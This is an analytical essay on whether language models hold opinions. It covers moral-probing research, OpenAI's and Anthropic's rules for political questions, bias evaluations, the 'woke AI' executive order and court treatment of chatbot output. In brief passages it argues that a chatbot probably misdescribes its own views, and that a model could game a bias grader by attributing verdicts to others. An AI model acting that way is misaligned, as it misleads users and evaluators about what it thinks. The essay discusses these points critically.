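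Their experiment on activations is more convincing. They found a direction that separated good actions from bad ones and reversed the model's position along it while the model rated economic value. At the best layer, this raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Reversing the direction in the middle layers also improved its grammar ratings. Moral information had apparently been interfering with both kinds of rating, and the improvement suggests that the model had partly separate information about grammar and prices.

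Cho and colleagues found this kind of overlap in the activations of models that had only been pretrained, so it does not seem to come only from post-training. They suspect it comes from language itself, since people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and bargains.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found more separation within morality. He used small pretrained models and six moral themes from psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each theme, he trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from similar neutral ones. He then compared the probes' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The moral themes averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six other features, such as tense and topic, so the moral directions had something in common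 but were mostly distinct.

They may have emotional charge in common rather than morality. Sentences about betrayal and cruelty are more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not control for this. His probes detect whether a sentence is about loyalty, not whether the model approves of it.

These results need not conflict with the single axis that Lu and colleagues found. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over a whole sentence that a model was reading, while Lu and colleagues recorded them just before a model gave its verdict. A model might represent loyalty, grammar and the alphabet largely separately while it reads, and still use much the same signal to accept a claim about any of them.

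## Rules that already draw the line for machines

Companies that sell chatbots have to decide what a chatbot should reply when someone asks whether the estate tax is fair, even though researchers haven't settled what a model's activations track. Governments that buy chatbots face similar decisions, and so do courts when someone submits a machine's output as evidence. Their rules serve as working tests of what counts as opinion.

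### What developers tell their models

The rules for ChatGPT are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. Under the version of 27 October 2025, a model should answer factual questions from the best evidence and chat respectfully about tastes, such as anchovy ice cream. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually give the context and take no stance, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise later updates, the latest on 18 August 2026, but the summaries mention no change to these rules.

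Most of this sorts questions by subject matter. The exception for slavery depends instead on whether a question has one right answer, and so do several of OpenAI's examples:

| Question | Reply that OpenAI wants |
|---|---|
| Should tall people be allowed to play sports? | A plain yes |
| Is it okay to celebrate Independence Day? | A warm yes |
| Would it be okay to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war? | Yes |
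| Should taxes on the wealthy go up? | Arguments for and against |
| Is it better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder? | The advantages of each |

All five questions require a value judgement. OpenAI wants a direct answer where there is no "moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", so somebody has to decide which opposing perspectives are valid. Independence Day is a doubtful case because some Americans object to celebrating it, yet OpenAI counts a reply that dwells on the nation's failings as a violation.

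Under these rules, ChatGPT should answer that 391 is not prime. It would probably treat the two poems as a matter of taste, though Kant would have disputed that. The bridge may come under a separate rule against giving definitive advice on important matters when a licensed professional would be better placed to give it. A chatbot that followed this rule would refer the city to an engineer whether or not it had an opinion about the bridge.

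The rules do not depend on whether the model holds any views. If a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, "I don't have any opinions on that" is an acceptable reply. But if a developer who has built a product on the model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the same reply breaks the rules, and the model should argue against the policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is a default that only explicit instructions can override. It also contrasts mathematics, where intelligence can often replace detailed rules, with ethics, where "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

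Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) says that Claude should not normally volunteer opinions on heated political issues, much as a civil servant would not. If someone asks directly, Claude may decline to share its view while acknowledging that it has one. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. The rule therefore covers the astronomer's view about Europa as well as the morality of abortion, and it is closer to the ordinary meaning of "opinion" than a rule based on subject matter is.

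It is less clear whether Claude has the view it declines to share. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. A model trained this way will tend to talk as if it had views. ChatGPT and Claude are similar kinds of system, so it would be surprising if one had political opinions that it kept to itself and the other had none. So at least one company probably has its chatbot describe itself wrongly.

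A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay about the first version of the spec, suggests that models should separate empirical claims from value judgements instead of presenting both sides. Asked about the estate tax, a model would report what is known about its revenue and its effects on saving, then say which values favour keeping it. This would work well for "safe" but less well for thick words such as "cruel", which describe and judge at once.

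### Grading the replies

Developers also test whether their models follow such rules. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored the replies from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
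- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

The third rule relies on the contrast of attitude, but the grader can assess only the wording. "The estate tax is unfair" would count against a model, but "critics call the estate tax unfair" would not. A model could therefore improve its score by attributing every verdict to someone else, whatever its own views.

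OpenAI found little bias in replies to neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias in replies to charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Expressing personal opinions was among the most common forms of bias. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual replies showed any sign of political bias, although at a billion replies a day that could still be nearly 100,000 biased replies daily. The company has since withdrawn GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT, so the scores don't describe what users get today.

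OpenAI used one of the models under test as the grader, which is a weakness, though it checked the grader's scores against reference replies written to illustrate the standard. Even those replies did not score zero for bias. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI's measurements don't match its talk of objectivity. He has a point, because four of the five kinds of bias concern how a model treats its user or presents a view, and a reply could avoid all five while misstating the revenue from the estate tax.

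Anthropic released a different measure in November 2025. The company conceded that nobody agrees on how to define or measure political bias, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). In the test, a model receives pairs of requests from opposing sides. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and then that the Act weakens it. A grader checks whether the model put equal effort into both replies, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

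According to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness*, the two Claude models tested scored 94 and 95 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. They were applying different standards of even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

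The paired test can reveal a slant that no single reply would show. But it doesn't reveal whether a model has an opinion, since a good barrister can argue either side of a case equally well while thinking her client is guilty. It also works only for topics on which both sides deserve equal effort. Equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would get a high score and leave readers worse informed. Someone has to exclude such topics first, which requires the same judgement about valid perspectives as applying OpenAI's rules.

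### Neutrality as a condition of sale

Anthropic published its measure during what Fortune (2025) describes as the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". On 23 July 2025, the president had signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them.

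The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their buying procedures. Agencies must obtain basic documents from vendors, such as a description of the model and a policy on acceptable use, and give users a way to report output that breaks either condition. They can ask for more detail about training and testing, but should generally not demand a model's weights.

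The two conditions differ mostly in subject matter, with facts under the first and ideological judgements under the second. But the second also depends on what the developer intends and discloses. A company whose system prompt tells its chatbot to oppose the estate tax breaks the rule if it hides the instruction, but may be able to comply by publishing it. An unintended slant that a model picked up from its training text does not break this part of the rule.

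The best case for the order is that it doesn't need a theory of machine opinion. A government can specify what it buys, as any customer can, and an auditor can check a system prompt or a training instruction. The guidance also doesn't require perfect neutrality, which no vendor could prove.

The strongest objection is that deciding what counts as ideological is itself an ideological judgement. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and a later president could list border security or free trade instead. Vendors who want contracts then have a reason to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes, which would make their models less neutral.

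One of the order's own complaints illustrates the difficulty. A model told a user not to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. That reply was absurd, and OpenAI's rules require the opposite answer. But the opposite answer is also a moral judgement, so the complaint must be that the model made a bad judgement, rather than that it made one at all. For this reason, the rules on disclosure seem workable to me, while the demand for neutrality will give clear results only where nearly everyone already agrees.

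### What a court can prove false

American courts have long had to separate fact from opinion, because a person can sue over a false statement of fact but not over an insulting opinion. The leading case is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). After a brawl at an Ohio school wrestling match, a newspaper columnist wrote that everyone at the match knew the coach, Michael Milkovich, had lied under oath at a hearing. The newspaper argued that this was opinion.

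In Milkovich v. Lorain Journal, the Supreme Court refused to exempt everything a writer calls an opinion from defamation law. It reasoned that "in my opinion Jones is a liar" can damage Jones as much as "Jones is a liar" does, because both imply facts. On matters of public concern, it held, the Constitution fully protects an opinion only if it has no "provably false factual connotation". A court could determine whether Milkovich had committed perjury by comparing his testimony with other evidence.

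This test works well on sentences about the bridge and the poems. Putting "in my opinion" before a chatbot's claim that "the engineer invented her measurements" makes no difference. "The second poem is dreadful" is safe, unless the chatbot adds that the poet copied it. The test is less clear about sincere claims that nobody can check yet, such as the astronomer's about microbes on Europa, and about words like "wasteful", which can imply checkable facts in one article and express only dislike in another.

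Courts have begun to apply defamation law to chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was being sued for embezzlement. Nobody had accused him of this, so the claim was provably false. A Georgia court still ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as stating actual facts. The journalist had seen ChatGPT's warnings about errors and had other information to check the output against. By this reasoning, whether a sentence is a statement of fact depends partly on who reads it. The defence will become harder to use as chatbots grow more accurate and people have better reason to trust them.

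The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. It examined the company's conduct and did not have to decide whether ChatGPT believed what it wrote.

### Machine output as expert testimony

In evidence law, "opinion" means a conclusion drawn from facts rather than a subjective judgement. A witness who reports that a lorry hit the bridge is describing what she saw. An engineer who testifies that the impact cut the support's strength by a third is giving an opinion, because she used special knowledge to reach that conclusion. It is still an opinion even if no competent engineer would dispute it.

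Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert testimony only if it would help the court and the side offering it shows that it is more likely than not based on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In August 2025, a committee of judges and lawyers proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to machine output offered without an expert witness, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule is not in force. It must still pass several stages, including review by the Supreme Court and Congress, and could not take effect before December 2027 on the usual timetable.

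The contrast here concerns process. A judge would ask whether the machine did a task that takes expertise when people do it, and then whether it did the task reliably. The judge would not need to know whether the machine takes its premises to support its conclusion. For example, if the city offered a chatbot's estimate of the bridge's remaining load, a court could ask whether three steel samples were enough data and how often similar estimates had turned out right. Deciding how much reliability is enough would again involve inductive risk.

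Deciding which tools count as simple instruments would be harder. A calculator that divides 391 by 17 surely does, and a language model surely doesn't, but a scanner that labels hairline marks as cracks could be classed either way. Some critics also fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to submit a machine's conclusions without an expert whom the other side can question. The poems will rarely reach a court, though a copyright case might depend on whether one is too similar to another, and a program's answer would mix measurement with judgement.

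### Approximate neutrality

Developers and the US government both aim for neutrality, but Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that a machine cannot be completely neutral. Developers have to choose what a model learns from and which replies to reward, users bring their own slant to a conversation, and people disagree about what neutrality would be. Fisher and her colleagues agree with Joseph Raz that neutrality comes in degrees, so they propose eight ways to get closer to it, including declining to answer, presenting a range of reasonable views, being open about a bias, and letting people choose among models with different leanings.

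One could reply that an answer can only be "closer" to neutral if there is a neutral point to approach. People who disagree about what a neutral answer to the estate tax question is will also disagree about which of two answers is nearer to it. This problem arises in practice with refusals. Fisher and her colleagues treat refusal as one way to approximate neutrality, while OpenAI counts a refusal to discuss politics as bias unless there is a good reason for it.

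I think the reply defeats the idea of a single scale of neutrality but doesn't rule out narrower comparisons. If a chatbot writes three careful paragraphs for one party and two grudging sentences for the other, making the replies more equal reduces an obvious difference, whatever perfect neutrality would be. Someone still has to choose the two sides and what to compare.

Opponents can also check one another. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the Stanford economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. Democrats had less reason than Republicans to complain of such a slant, so agreement between the parties is better evidence than either party's view alone. Prompting could also move many models to a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. Users' trust is an imperfect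 measure of neutrality, because a Republican and a Democrat might both be content with a summary of the estate tax debate that left out everyone who agrees with neither of them.
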